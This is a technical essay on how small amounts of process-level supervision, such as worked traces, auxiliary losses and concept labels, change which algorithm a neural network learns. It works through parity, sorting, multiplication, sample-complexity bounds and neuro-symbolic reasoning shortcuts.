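# How little process-level supervision is needed to change which algorithm a model learns

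## What it means to change a model's algorithm and not only its answers

Training a neural network means repeatedly making small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs match the ones its developers want. Two networks can give the same answers on every training example but compute them in different ways, and then disagree when the inputs change. Some researchers therefore add information about the intermediate steps to the training, sometimes very little, and check whether this changes how the network computes its answers.

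Parity is a small example. The task is to say whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. One procedure counts all the ones and looks up whether the total is odd or even. Another reads the string from left to right and keeps a single running bit, which flips at every one. For the string 1, 0, 1, the running bit goes 1, 1, 0, and the final 0 means "even".

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, wrote both procedures as programs and compiled them into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention step, which moves information between positions in the sequence, followed by a small feedforward network, which works on each position separately. Counting fits in one layer, because attention can total the ones and the feedforward network can look up whether the total is odd or even.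 Updating the running bit takes roughly one layer per position.

The two procedures give identical answers on strings of up to 20 bits. They also agree on a 30-bit string with 6 ones, but not on one with 24, because a table learned from strings of at most 20 bits has no entry for 24. The running bit needs no such entry. Shaw and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 20 bits, with only the right answers as targets, and tested them on strings of 21 to 40 bits. Every variant behaved like the counter, with some success on longer strings but none on strings with more ones than any training string. Counting took a longer program (31 rules against 7, after removing those the training data didn't require) but needed the fewest layers. In *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) call such solutions shortcuts and found that standard training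 converges to them on a wide range of step-by-step tasks.

A model's *algorithm* is the procedure the trained network uses internally to turn input into output, as far as tests can identify it. *Outcome supervision* is a training signal that depends only on the final answer, here "odd" or "even". *Process-level supervision* is any signal about how the model reaches the answer. Shaw and colleagues also tried process-level supervision, recording the value of every variable in every layer while a program ran and training the feedforward weights to reproduce those values. The resulting networks succeeded and failed on the same test strings as the recorded program, stripped down in the same way. But the compiler had already set the attention weights, so the experiment does not show whether the same signal would be enough for a network that learns everything from scratch.

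### When two networks run the same algorithm

The clause "as far as tests can identify it" is needed because weights are a poor guide to which algorithm a model runs. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that separately trained transformers had equivalent mechanisms in almost unrelated directions of their internal state. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives a workable criterion. Two networks share an interpretation if one abstract program describes cause and effect in both, so that changing a variable in the program has the same effect as changing its counterpart in either network. By that standard, a two-layer network and a six-layer network can run the same algorithm.

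Networks with the same design and training data can learn different algorithms. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, showed this for modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained 100 two-layer transformers to sort 16 numbers, identical except for their random starting weights. In 26% of them, both attention layers did part of the sorting; in the rest, the second layer was unnecessary. All the networks sorted perfectly at the training length, but only those that used both layers kept working on longer lists. Raising the scale of the second layer's starting weights from 0.010 to 0.013 made every network use both layers, without any information about the sorting steps. A single network that generalises better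 after process-level supervision is therefore weak evidence that the supervision changed its algorithm. The comparison needs many random seeds, with the same starting weights and architecture in the runs with and without supervision.

### Kinds of intermediate signal

With step-level reward, a grader scores each step the model writes, so a wrong running bit at position 7 lowers the reward even if the final answer is right. The grader is often a trained model, called a *process reward model*. Worked solutions put the steps into the training text, and the model learns to write them before the answer, as a *chain of thought*. Auxiliary targets require an inner layer to predict an intermediate quantity. For example, *ORION* (Gokul and Meher, 2026) minimises the usual error on the answer plus λ times the error on the predicted intermediate states, where λ sets the weight of the *auxiliary loss*.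 Structural labels mark how a problem breaks down into steps, such as which earlier position a step depends on, without supplying any values. Written reasons explain in ordinary language why an answer or an action is right.

### Probes, patching and unfamiliar inputs

A *probe* is a small model, often a linear one, that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. For parity, they might record the activations at position 10 for many strings and train a probe to predict the parity of the first ten bits. If the probe succeeds on new strings, the activations contain that information. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) advise caution even about this conclusion. A powerful probe can compute the quantity itself, so they recommend also training the same probe on random labels. The probe's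 selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. They also note that a failed probe may simply be too weak, and that a successful probe doesn't show whether any later layer uses the information.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, give a clear example of that last gap. Their transformers report the digit at position *D* of a number *N* written in base *B*. The textbook formula is ⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*, which gives 15 for *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1. The networks answered 99.83% of held-out cases correctly. Linear probes at the input position that holds *D* recovered *B*^*D* with an R² of 1.00 and the quotient *N*/*B*^*D* with an R² of 0.96. This resembles the textbook method, but some of these quantities were almost as readable from the random weights before training.

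Darade and Thorat then replaced what the output positions read from the *D* position with what they read there in a run on another input. The answer never changed when the two inputs differed only in *N* or only in *B*, but it switched to the other input's answer in 99.84% of cases when they differed only in *D*. If that route had carried the quotient, differences in *N* and *B* would also have changed the answer. The test covers only one route through the network, but a wider search also found that *N*, *B* and *D* are carried mostly separately and combined late.

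Auxiliary losses make this problem worse because they train the network to make the quantity readable. If a probe then succeeds, it shows little more than that this training worked.

The replacement Darade and Thorat used is a form of *activation patching*. As Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe it, the experimenter overwrites some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, and observes the effect on the output. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, score the effect as follows. Let LD be the log-probability of the "clean" input's answer minus that of the "corrupted" input's answer. Patching clean activations into the corrupted run gives

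(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted),

which is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully restores the clean answer.

Patching distinguishes the two parity procedures well. In a network that updates a running bit, flipping the bit at position 10 after the network computes it but before position 11 reads it also flips the final answer. In a one-layer counter, the last position reads all the inputs directly, so patching position 10 after the attention step doesn't change the final answer.

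The result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If one string has four ones and the other six, swapping the counts leaves the answer at "even", so a count on which the network fully depends looks irrelevant. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) lists the choice of corrupted prompt among the method's pitfalls and recommends using several sets of prompts. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different metrics and ways of corrupting the input can lead to different conclusions, and suggests that some corruptions may push the network into states it never normally enters. Null results are even weaker evidence. Barez and colleagues point out that removing information may have no effect because the network holds a second copy or has another pathway.

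An *out-of-distribution test* uses inputs unlike the training data, where algorithms that agreed in training may give different answers. It needs no access to the network's internals, so it is the easiest of these tests to run and the only one outsiders can use. It is also the most direct test of whether a change of algorithm matters in use. But it identifies an algorithm only by its pattern of errors, and different algorithms can produce the same pattern. Shaw and colleagues had a version of the running-bit program that finds its neighbours by absolute position. Training on 20 bits leaves positions 21 and up undefined, so this version fails on every longer string, and someone who tested length alone could mistake it for an algorithm that counts poorly. Breaking accuracy down by length and by number of ones distinguishes the two.

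Success on longer inputs also doesn't show that a model has learned the more elaborate or more "genuine" algorithm. When Gatmiry and colleagues switched from sorting to finding the minimum of a list, the pattern reversed, and the networks that relied on one attention layer generalised better. Their explanation is that each solution has its own rare failures, and the solution whose failures become common on longer lists generalises worse. Li and colleagues got consistent results from probes, patching and length tests, yet they still describe the signatures they found as necessary but not sufficient for the algorithm. That seems the right standard for the whole subject, because agreement between the three methods rules out only the rival algorithms that someone has thought of.

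### The written trace and the internal computation

A *trace* is the record of intermediate steps for one example, whether a person, a program or a model wrote it. A model can write a correct trace without computing the way the trace describes. For example, it could get every running parity right by counting all the ones so far instead of updating the previous parity. *Transformer Working Memory Enables Regular Language Reasoning and Natural Language Length Extrapolation* (2023) discusses this risk for training text that alternates input bits with running parities, where attention may ignore the written parities and still sum the input bits. The usual remedy adds a recency bias, a built-in preference for nearby positions, so that the parity just written is easier to use than the distant bits. Liu and colleagues obtained the step-by-step solution by combining this kind of training text with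 a recency bias, so their result is partly due to the architecture and not only to the traces.

A model can also stop writing the steps and still answer correctly. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) proves that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn a parity from written steps and then, as training shortens the written part, output the answer directly. One layer cannot run the steps one after another, so the model does not produce the direct answer by working through the same steps internally. Even when a model does write steps, its answer may not depend on them.

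### Installing a procedure and selecting one

Process-level supervision can install a procedure that the network would not otherwise have found, or select one that it already has or that training on answers would sometimes produce. Parity is an example of installing a procedure. According to *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024), for a model of fixed size, learning the parity of a fixed half of *n* random bits from answers alone takes a number of training steps that grows exponentially with *n*. When the training text included the cumulative parities, a transformer learned the parity of the first 200 bits out of 400. Mixing easy and hard strings makes parity easier to learn from answers alone, which may be why answers were enough for Shaw and colleagues' short strings.

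Li and colleagues' work is closer to selecting an algorithm. Their models learn one of two procedures, and which one they learn can vary even when only the order of the training data differs. A preliminary task can also influence the outcome. For large language models, *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) hypothesizes that training for reasoning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it could already perform, such as checking a result.

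It is not always clear whether training has changed a model's algorithm. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the activations of a base model, Llama-3.1-8B, that induces backtracking when added to a reasoning model built on the same base, but not when added to the base model itself. Fine-tuning appears to have produced a new behaviour by using a representation the base model already had.

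In principle, choosing between two procedures that a model could already learn takes very little information, while specifying a procedure that is new to it takes more. If a tiny amount of supervision changes which procedure the model learns, that is no reason to expect the same amount to teach it a new one. Researchers can check whether a procedure is new by looking for it without the supervision, across many seeds or in the model before fine-tuning.

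### What counts as a little supervision

The *dose* is how much process-level supervision the model received. Researchers measure it as a share of examples, a share of steps, a number of labels or a number of training tokens (the word fragments that language models process). These measures can rank two experiments in opposite orders. Suppose a training set has 10,000 parity strings of 21 bits, so each has 20 running bits before the answer.

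| Supervision | Share of examples | Share of steps | Labels | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One running bit, at position 10, on every string | 100% | 5% | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All 20 running bits on 100 strings | 1% | 1% | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| A 50-token explanation on 100 strings | 1% | no clear value | 100 | 5,000 |

The single-bit labels provide a hundred times as much supervision as the full traces if we measure by annotated examples, as for a theoretical bound, and five times as much if we measure by labelling budget. Compared with the explanations, they provide a hundred times as much measured in labels but only twice as much measured in tokens.

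The doses also constrain the network differently. The single bit applies to every string, but it doesn't specify how to reach position 10, so a network can match it by counting the first ten bits. The full traces specify the whole procedure, but on the other 99% of the training set the network can still use any method that gets the answer right. The effort needed to produce the supervision also varies. A program can generate running bits automatically, whereas a person who checks one step of a long proof may have to read everything before it. With an auxiliary loss, the weight λ changes the strength of the signal without changing any column of the table.

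Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a paper on the theory of deep learning, that neither the amount nor the kind of intermediate supervision needed for efficient learning is well understood. They study compositional sparsity, the property of functions that break down into a manageable number of small functions with only a few inputs each. The running bit is an example, since each step needs only the previous bit and the current input. They prove that every efficiently computable function has this property. Examples of each small function are then enough to learn the whole, but learning from inputs and final answers alone can be infeasible in the worst case, under standard assumptions from cryptography. The open question is how much supervision, and of what kind, is needed between these two extremes.

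## How many annotated examples suffice in principle

Each training example rules out the candidate procedures that would have given a different result on it. An example with a trace usually rules out more of them than an example with only an answer, because a wrong procedure can reach the right answer through wrong steps. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) turns this idea into a formula for how many annotated examples are enough.

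### What one trace is worth

In their setting, a hypothesis is a function that takes an input and returns both a trace and an answer. The learner chooses from a class *H* of such functions, one of which, *h*\*, is correct. A hypothesis *h* counts as wrong if its answers differ from those of *h*\* on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Traces are used in training but are not evaluated at test time.

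To measure how easily the data expose a wrong hypothesis, Altabaa and colleagues define

I(*h*) = −log Pr[*h* gives the same trace and the same answer as *h*\*],

where the probability is over random inputs and the logarithm is natural. A hypothesis that matches *h*\* on half of all inputs has I(*h*) = 0.69, and one that never matches has I(*h*) = ∞. The *CoT information* of the class (CoT is short for chain of thought), or simply I, is the smallest I(*h*) among the wrong hypotheses. It therefore describes the wrong hypothesis that is hardest to expose.

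The proof takes only a few lines. A wrong hypothesis matches one random annotated example with probability at most e^(−I), so it matches *m* independent examples with probability at most e^(−*m*I). There are at most |*H*| wrong hypotheses, so the probability that any of them matches all the data is at most |*H*|·e^(−*m*I). This is no more than δ if

*m* ≥ (log|*H*| + log(1/δ)) / I.

With that many annotated examples, the learner can pick any hypothesis that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, its answers will be wrong on at most a fraction ε of inputs.

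For plain examples, which have an answer but no trace, the same steps give the formula with ε in place of I. This is because a wrong hypothesis gives the right answer with probability below 1 − ε, which is at most e^(−ε). I is at least ε, since matching both the trace and the answer can't be more likely than matching the answer alone. One annotated example therefore replaces roughly I/ε plain examples.

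Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses, ε and δ are both 0.01, and I is 0.2, which means that even the wrong hypothesis that is hardest to detect fails to match 18% of annotated examples. The numerator is 6.9 + 4.6 = 11.5, so about 1,150 plain examples or 58 annotated ones are enough. These are upper bounds on the number needed. Altabaa and colleagues also prove a lower bound. With fewer than log(1/δ)/I annotated examples, here 23, the chance that some wrong hypothesis fits all of them is at least δ.

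The size of I depends on what the traces reveal. In one of their examples, the task is to recognise strings that contain a hidden word, with its letters in order but possibly with other letters between them. The trace records when the recogniser moves on to the next letter of the word, so the trace of a single string that contains the word reveals all of it.

Altabaa and colleagues also ran simulations with finite automata, machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. (The running bit for parity is a two-state automaton.) The answer was whether the machine ended in its accepting state, and the trace was the list of states it visited. For strings of ten symbols, the theory predicted that learning the machine perfectly would take about 600 times fewer annotated examples than plain ones. Over 500 trials, the measured saving was between 100-fold and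 1,000-fold. Traces of longer strings were more informative because they covered more of the machine's transitions. Revealing more of each trace helped less and less, because the early states contained most of the information.

A second simulation shows how much the saving depends on the task. Each new bit was set by applying a threshold to a weighted sum of the previous eight bits, and the answer was the sixteenth bit produced this way. The theory predicted a sixfold saving, and the measured saving was about fivefold.

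Other work studies how the number of examples needed grows with the length of the trace. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that with full traces the number need not grow, provided the rule for producing the next token comes from a class of finite VC dimension (a measure of the class's richness). With answers alone, the number can grow at essentially any rate up to linear in the length, according to the survey of results in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026). *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) gives a related guarantee when all traces come from one source, fixed in advance, a condition that annotators who solve the same problem in different ways would not meet.

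### A few traces among many plain examples

Traces are usually scarcer than answers, so Altabaa and colleagues extend the result to mixed data. With γ plain examples for each annotated one, the number of annotated examples that suffices is

*m* = (log|*H*| + log(1/δ)) / (γε + I).

Each annotated example contributes I, each plain example contributes ε, and the total has to reach log|*H*| + log(1/δ). In the example above, 10 annotated examples contribute 2.0 of the necessary 11.5, and 951 plain examples contribute the rest. Traces on about 1% of the data thus reduce the total number of examples by about a sixth. This reduction is useful, but it is only proportional to what the traces contribute to the total, and nothing in the formula would make a small number of them decisive.

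### Rivals that give the same answers

The analysis changes if the aim is for the model to learn a particular algorithm and not only to give right answers. Altabaa and colleagues count a hypothesis as wrong only if its answers are wrong, so the calculation below extends their argument and is not one of their results.

Suppose that *K* rival algorithms give the right answer on every input. Plain examples exclude none of them, however many there are. Now suppose that, for each rival, the right algorithm's trace differs from the rival's on a fraction *p* of inputs. One rival survives *m* random traces with probability (1 − *p*)^*m*, so the chance that any of the *K* survives is at most *K*(1 − *p*)^*m*. This falls to δ or below once

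*m* ≥ (log *K* + log(1/δ)) / −log(1 − *p*).

For δ = 0.01, the number of traces that suffices is:

| Share of traces that expose a given rival | 10 rivals | 1,000 rivals | 1,000,000 rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 17 | 27 |
| 10% | 66 | 110 | 175 |
| 1% | 688 | 1,146 | 1,833 |

The number of traces needed depends much more on how often a trace exposes a rival than on how many rivals there are. In the top row, a thousand times as many rivals adds only ten traces. Choosing which examples to annotate may therefore be worthwhile, if someone knows which inputs make the rivals' steps diverge.

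The formula does not include the number of plain examples. Seventeen traces are 0.17% of a training set of 10,000 examples and 0.0017% of a set of a million, but they rule out the same alternative algorithms in both. A very small share of annotated examples can therefore be enough, in principle, to distinguish between algorithms that fit the rest of the data equally well. For the same reason, the percentage used in one experiment is a poor guide to the percentage needed in another.

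The nearest published result concerns rival procedures that agree on the training inputs but give different answers elsewhere, as the two parity procedures do on long strings. Altabaa and colleagues define a version of CoT information that counts a hypothesis as wrong if it errs on the *test* inputs, while the traces still come from the training inputs. For finite automata, traces on short strings can be enough for test strings of any length, because the machine uses the same transitions at every length. There are 3⁶ = 729 automata with three states and two symbols once the starting and accepting states are fixed. If every state is at most two symbols from the start, their bound gives I ≥ 1/8, so 90 random traces suffice at δ = 0.01. Answers on short strings don't guarantee this in general, and neither do traces if the training strings never reach some of the transitions.

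### Where the argument fails

Traces may be unrelated to the answer, as when a trace copies the input in reverse. If every way of producing traces can be combined with every way of producing answers, a wrong hypothesis can still produce perfect traces. Altabaa and colleagues show that I then falls to its value for answers alone. In this case *p* is also zero for rivals that already give the right answers, so no number of traces helps against them.

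A subtler version of this problem arises when a parity network writes correct running bits by counting instead of updating the previous bit. In the theory, networks that use these two methods are the same hypothesis, because a hypothesis is only a function from inputs to traces and answers. The calculation therefore concerns which steps a model would write, not how it computes them.

It also matters that the hypothesis class contains the right hypothesis. Some traces describe steps that the model cannot reproduce, such as a worked solution that refers to a diagram the model never sees. Altabaa and colleagues give an extreme case in which some hypothesis gets every answer right but every hypothesis gets every trace wrong. All hypotheses then have the same error on the trace and answer together, so a learner that minimises this error has no basis for choosing among them and would do better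 to discard the traces. Occasional mistakes by annotators cause a milder version of the problem, because a single wrong trace excludes the right hypothesis if the learner requires a perfect fit.

The short list of rivals is also a large assumption. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings. If each setting were a separate rival that half of all traces would rule out, the formula would give 16 million traces. That overstates the problem because many settings compute the same function. But a large network can also implement patchworks, which follow the intended steps on the annotated inputs and use a shortcut everywhere else. Seventeen traces can't rule out a patchwork built around those seventeen inputs. The small numbers in the table apply only if something other than the traces, such as the architecture or a preference for simple solutions, has already reduced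 the options to a few algorithms that the model applies to every input.

Finally, data can identify a procedure that gradient descent, the usual training method, would not find. Suppose the answer is the parity of some unknown subset of 400 bits. There are 2^400 subsets, and any wrong one disagrees with the right one on half of all strings, so 407 random strings with answers are enough to identify the right subset at δ = 0.01. A computer can find it from these examples by solving linear equations, but gradient descent can need exponentially many steps if it isn't given intermediate parities. The learners in the finite-automaton simulations avoided this difficulty because they listed every automaton that fitted the data and chose one at random.

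A model may learn the intended algorithm without any traces if training already favours it, as it did in Gatmiry and colleagues' sorting networks after a small change to the starting weights.

### Rewarding steps and rewarding results

A theorem about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process-level supervision, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps. They suggest that if step-level rewards work better in practice, the likely cause is a limitation of the training algorithms, not a lack of information in the outcomes.

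Their learner has a fixed set of *n* recorded trajectories, each a sequence of states and actions. With process-level supervision it also sees the reward for every action, and with outcome supervision it sees only the total. Jia and colleagues recover the missing rewards by regression. They look for a reward function whose values, added up along each trajectory, come closest to the recorded totals, and then give the estimated step rewards to any standard algorithm. For a policy (a rule for choosing actions), the resulting error in its estimated value is at most of the order of

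*H*^(3/2) · √(*C* · log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*),

where *R* is the set of candidate reward functions. The coverage constant *C* compares how often the policy takes each action in each state with how often the recorded data do, and is the largest such ratio.

The regression could go wrong if errors on different steps cancelled in the total. The proof limits this by using states that many trajectories pass through. If the estimate is too high before such a state and too low after it, the errors may cancel on one trajectory, but the totals will be off on other trajectories that combine different beginnings and endings.

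Later work measured the extra data needed more precisely. Ren and Xie (2026) show in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that learning from total rewards takes on the order of *H*⁴/ε² trajectories when coverage is good, where ε is now the permitted shortfall in reward. The known lower bound with step rewards is *H*³/ε². The extra factor of *H* is unavoidable and comes entirely from compressing *H* rewards into one number.

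They also show that the result depends on a trajectory's reward being the sum of its step rewards. If a trajectory earns a reward only when every step succeeds, the number of trajectories needed can grow as 2^*H* even with good coverage. For 20 steps, their worst-case bound is above 260,000. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, find a similar split when the learner collects its own data. Outcome rewards suffice under a coverage condition and suitable assumptions about the candidate functions, but on some two-step problems they require exponentially more data than step rewards do.

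None of this contradicts Altabaa and colleagues' *CoT Information*, because the two theories compare different kinds of supervision. *CoT Information* compares examples that hide the steps with examples that show them. Jia and colleagues compare one overall mark for a solution with a mark for each step, and every state and action is visible in both cases.

The coverage condition is also much harder to meet for language models. Suppose each step in the recorded data is right half the time. If different routes return to the same few states, *C* can stay near 2. But a language model's state is usually the whole text so far, so routes never rejoin. About one recorded trajectory in a million (2^20) has 20 right steps in a row, so *C* is about a million. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, in this token-by-token setting, coverage of states and actions essentially becomes coverage of whole trajectories.

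Their theorem also concerns how much reward a policy earns. Two algorithms that always earn the same total are equally good by that standard, so the theorem gives no reason to expect that training on outcome rewards will produce one rather than the other.

### Counting unintended concepts

For most networks, nobody can list the rival algorithms. Neuro-symbolic models are an exception. In these models, a neural network turns raw input into concepts, and fixed logical rules turn the concepts into an answer. Training normally supplies only the answers. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) study *reasoning shortcuts*, in which the model fits the training answers as well as possible but learns the wrong concepts. In their example, a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians can stop at all the right times while classifying pedestrians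 as red lights. If the same concepts later guide an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, it might not stop for pedestrians.

Under two assumptions, Marconato and colleagues can count the shortcuts. The input has to determine the true concepts, and the concepts have to determine the answer. Let *g* be a combination of true concepts, β the rules, and α the map from true concepts to the ones the network reports. The number of maps that fit all the answers is the number of α for which

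β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every combination *g* in the training data.

One of these maps is intended, and the others are shortcuts. Even infinite data may not remove the shortcuts, as *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) points out. A concept label adds the condition that α(*g*) = *g* for the labelled combination, or for only part of it if only that part is labelled.

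If the only concepts in the driving example are "pedestrian" and "red light", the possible maps can be counted. With neither present the answer is "go", so the network must report that neither is present. The other three combinations (pedestrian only, red light only, both) all mean "stop", so the network can report any of the three for each and still answer correctly. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps, of which 26 are shortcuts, and no number of correct stop-or-go answers can rule any of them out. Full concept labels for one of the "stop" combinations leave 9 maps, labels for two leave 3, and labels for all three leave only the intended map.

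A model's architecture can remove the need for concept labels. If one network receives only the road and reports pedestrians, while another receives only the traffic light, the answers alone determine both concepts and rule out all 26 shortcuts. Neither network can report its object when nothing is there, since the car would stop for no reason, and each must report its object when that is the only reason to stop.

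How many labels a task needs depends on how its ambiguities are connected. In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) consider four symbols that stand for the digits 0 to 3, each used once. The first and fourth symbols must add up to 3, and so must the second and third. Eight assignments satisfy both rules. Labelling the second symbol as 1 fixes the third as 2 and leaves two assignments. (Takemura and colleagues report four, which is correct if digits may repeat, in which case there are 16 to begin with.) A label for the third symbol would then add no information, but a label for either the first or the fourth would determine both.

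Takemura and colleagues prove that, in favourable cases, the number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of alternative assignments. In the worst case, labelling every ambiguous symbol is enough. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) finds that concept labels cut the number of shortcuts dramatically, but that ruling out all of them takes a substantial number of labels. The two findings are compatible because independent ambiguities multiply the number of assignments. If a model could swap the concepts in each of fifty separate pairs, there would be 2^50 possible assignments. Fifty labels, one per pair, are enough to fix the assignment. That is only the base-2 logarithm of the number of assignments, but every label is needed, because leaving out any one leaves a shortcut.

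Checking a real system this way can be difficult. Takemura and colleagues show that counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in general. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) nevertheless concludes that many tasks don't contain enough information for a model to learn the right concepts. The count also doesn't determine which of the remaining maps a trained network will use. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) distinguishes the maps that the rules permit from those that an architecture can realise and those that optimisation selects. Finding out which maps optimisation selects requires training runs.

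## Multiplication: one extra number per digit

A transformer trained only on answers can fail to learn to multiply two four-digit numbers. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer from random weights on 80,800 such products. Each layer had four attention heads, each of which controls which positions the layer reads. The network wrote its answers with the units digit first. Trained only on the answers, it got about 81% of individual digits right but fewer than 1% of whole products. Training for 60 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 13 made no difference, and a network with twelve layers and eight heads did no better.

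The same two-layer design reached 100% when the training text began with worked steps that the researchers gradually deleted. It reached 99% without written steps when it was also trained to predict one extra number for each digit of the answer.

### The running sum

The extra number comes from doing long multiplication column by column. Number the digits from the right, starting at 0, so that 12 has a_0 = 2 and a_1 = 1, and 34 has b_0 = 4 and b_1 = 3. Column *k* contains every product a_i·b_j for which *i* + *j* = *k*. The running sum adds the carry from the column before:

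ĉ_k = Σ_{i+j=k} a_i·b_j + r_{k−1}, with r_{−1} = 0.

The last digit of ĉ_k is the answer's digit at position *k*, and the rest is the next carry, r_k = ⌊ĉ_k/10⌋. For 12 × 34:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Running sum ĉ_k | Digit written | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2×4 = 8 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 1 | 2×3 + 1×4 = 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×3 = 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, read from the bottom up, give 408.

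Earlier columns affect later digits only through the carry, and ĉ_k contains the carry, so a network that has computed ĉ_k no longer needs the products behind it. The digits already written can't replace ĉ_k because they leave out the carry. In 12 × 34, the tens digit would still be 0 if the running sum were 0 or 20 instead of 10. With four-digit numbers, the carries can be large. For 9999 × 9999, the running sums are 81, 170, 260, 350, 278, 189, 99 and 9, and the carry from 350 is 35. The fourth digit from the right depends on ten products, four in its own column and six through the carry.

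### Why training on answers stalls

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss and the gradient (the signal that adjusts the weights) separately for each digit of the answer. The standard network first learned the two rightmost digits and the leftmost one, and later the third from the right. Once it had learned a digit, that digit's gradient fell to almost zero. The only gradient then came from the four remaining digits, all in the middle, but their loss stopped falling. The twelve-layer network followed the same pattern. Bai and colleagues conclude that the network reaches a local optimum, where small changes to the weights don't reduce the loss, without learning which distant digits to combine.

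A calculation that is not in the paper suggests why small changes help so little. The table shows how well a network could do if it used only some of the four products in column 3, assuming random digits and ignoring the carry.

| Products used | Best possible accuracy on the digit | Squared error left in the column's sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 50% |
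| 3 | 27.0% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

A network that uses two of the four products predicts the digit hardly better than one that uses none, because the missing products can change the last digit to almost anything. Training on the digit therefore gives little reward for finding the first products, whereas training on the sum rewards each product equally.

### Two ways to supply the missing information

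*Implicit chain of thought* is training in which a model sees worked steps but ends up answering without writing them. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) did this by training one model to write the steps and another to predict the first model's internal states. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, found a simpler method that worked better. They trained a model on full worked solutions, then kept training it while deleting the steps a few tokens at a time, starting from the beginning. GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters, then got 99% of products of two nine-digit numbers right without writing any steps, compared with 0% after training on answers alone. For seven-digit numbers, results were worse when they deleted steps from the end, or deleted 16 tokens per epoch instead of 8.

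Bai and colleagues used the same method on their two-layer network. A worked solution for four-digit numbers has 46 tokens, so removing eight per epoch eliminates all the tokens after six epochs. For 8331 × 5015, the solution starts with 8331 × 5 = 41,655, adds 8331 × 10 = 83,310 to get 124,965, and continues with the hundreds and thousands. It contains totals of rows, one row for each digit of the second number, but not the column sums ĉ_k.

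The auxiliary loss supplies the column sums directly. Bai and colleagues attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to predict ĉ_k for each of the eight answer digits. They added the mean squared error of these predictions, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual loss. The network again learned the outer digits first, but this time it also learned the middle ones, with the sixth from the right coming last.

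### Evidence that the procedure changed

The standard network gets the middle digits wrong, so it doesn't compute the same function as the other two. Multiplication therefore differs from tasks on which two algorithms give the same answers throughout training. The supervision appears to have produced a procedure that training on answers did not produce in this setting. We would need evidence from inside the two successful networks to identify that procedure and to tell whether both use the same one.

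In one test, Bai and colleagues measured how much each input digit affects each output digit. They replaced a single input digit with a random one and recorded the change in the network's scores for each answer digit, using 1,000 samples per combination. In correct multiplication, a digit at position *i* can affect the answer at position *i* and at every position to its left. The implicit chain-of-thought network showed this pattern, but in the standard network the middle answer digits did not respond properly to the low input digits.

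They also trained linear probes to read ĉ_k from the second layer, after its attention step. For the third to seventh digits from the right, the average error was much lower in the implicit chain-of-thought network than in the standard one. The training text never stated ĉ_k, so the network must have developed this representation itself. The probe result also suggests that the network did not simply learn to carry out the written row-by-row steps internally, although Bai and colleagues did not probe for the row totals.

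The attention patterns suggest how the network computes each column of the multiplication. Each first-layer head reads one pair of digits and stores information about their product at the current position. Second-layer heads later retrieve this information from the relevant positions. For example, the third digit of the answer depends on a_2·b_0, a_1·b_1 and a_0·b_2. At the position of b_2, one first-layer head reads a_1 and b_1 and another reads a_0 and b_2, and the second layer retrieves information about both products when the network predicts the answer digit. The network's last layer also represents the ten digits as the corners of a pentagonal prism, with even digits on one pentagon and odd digits on the other. The standard network has no such visible arrangement.

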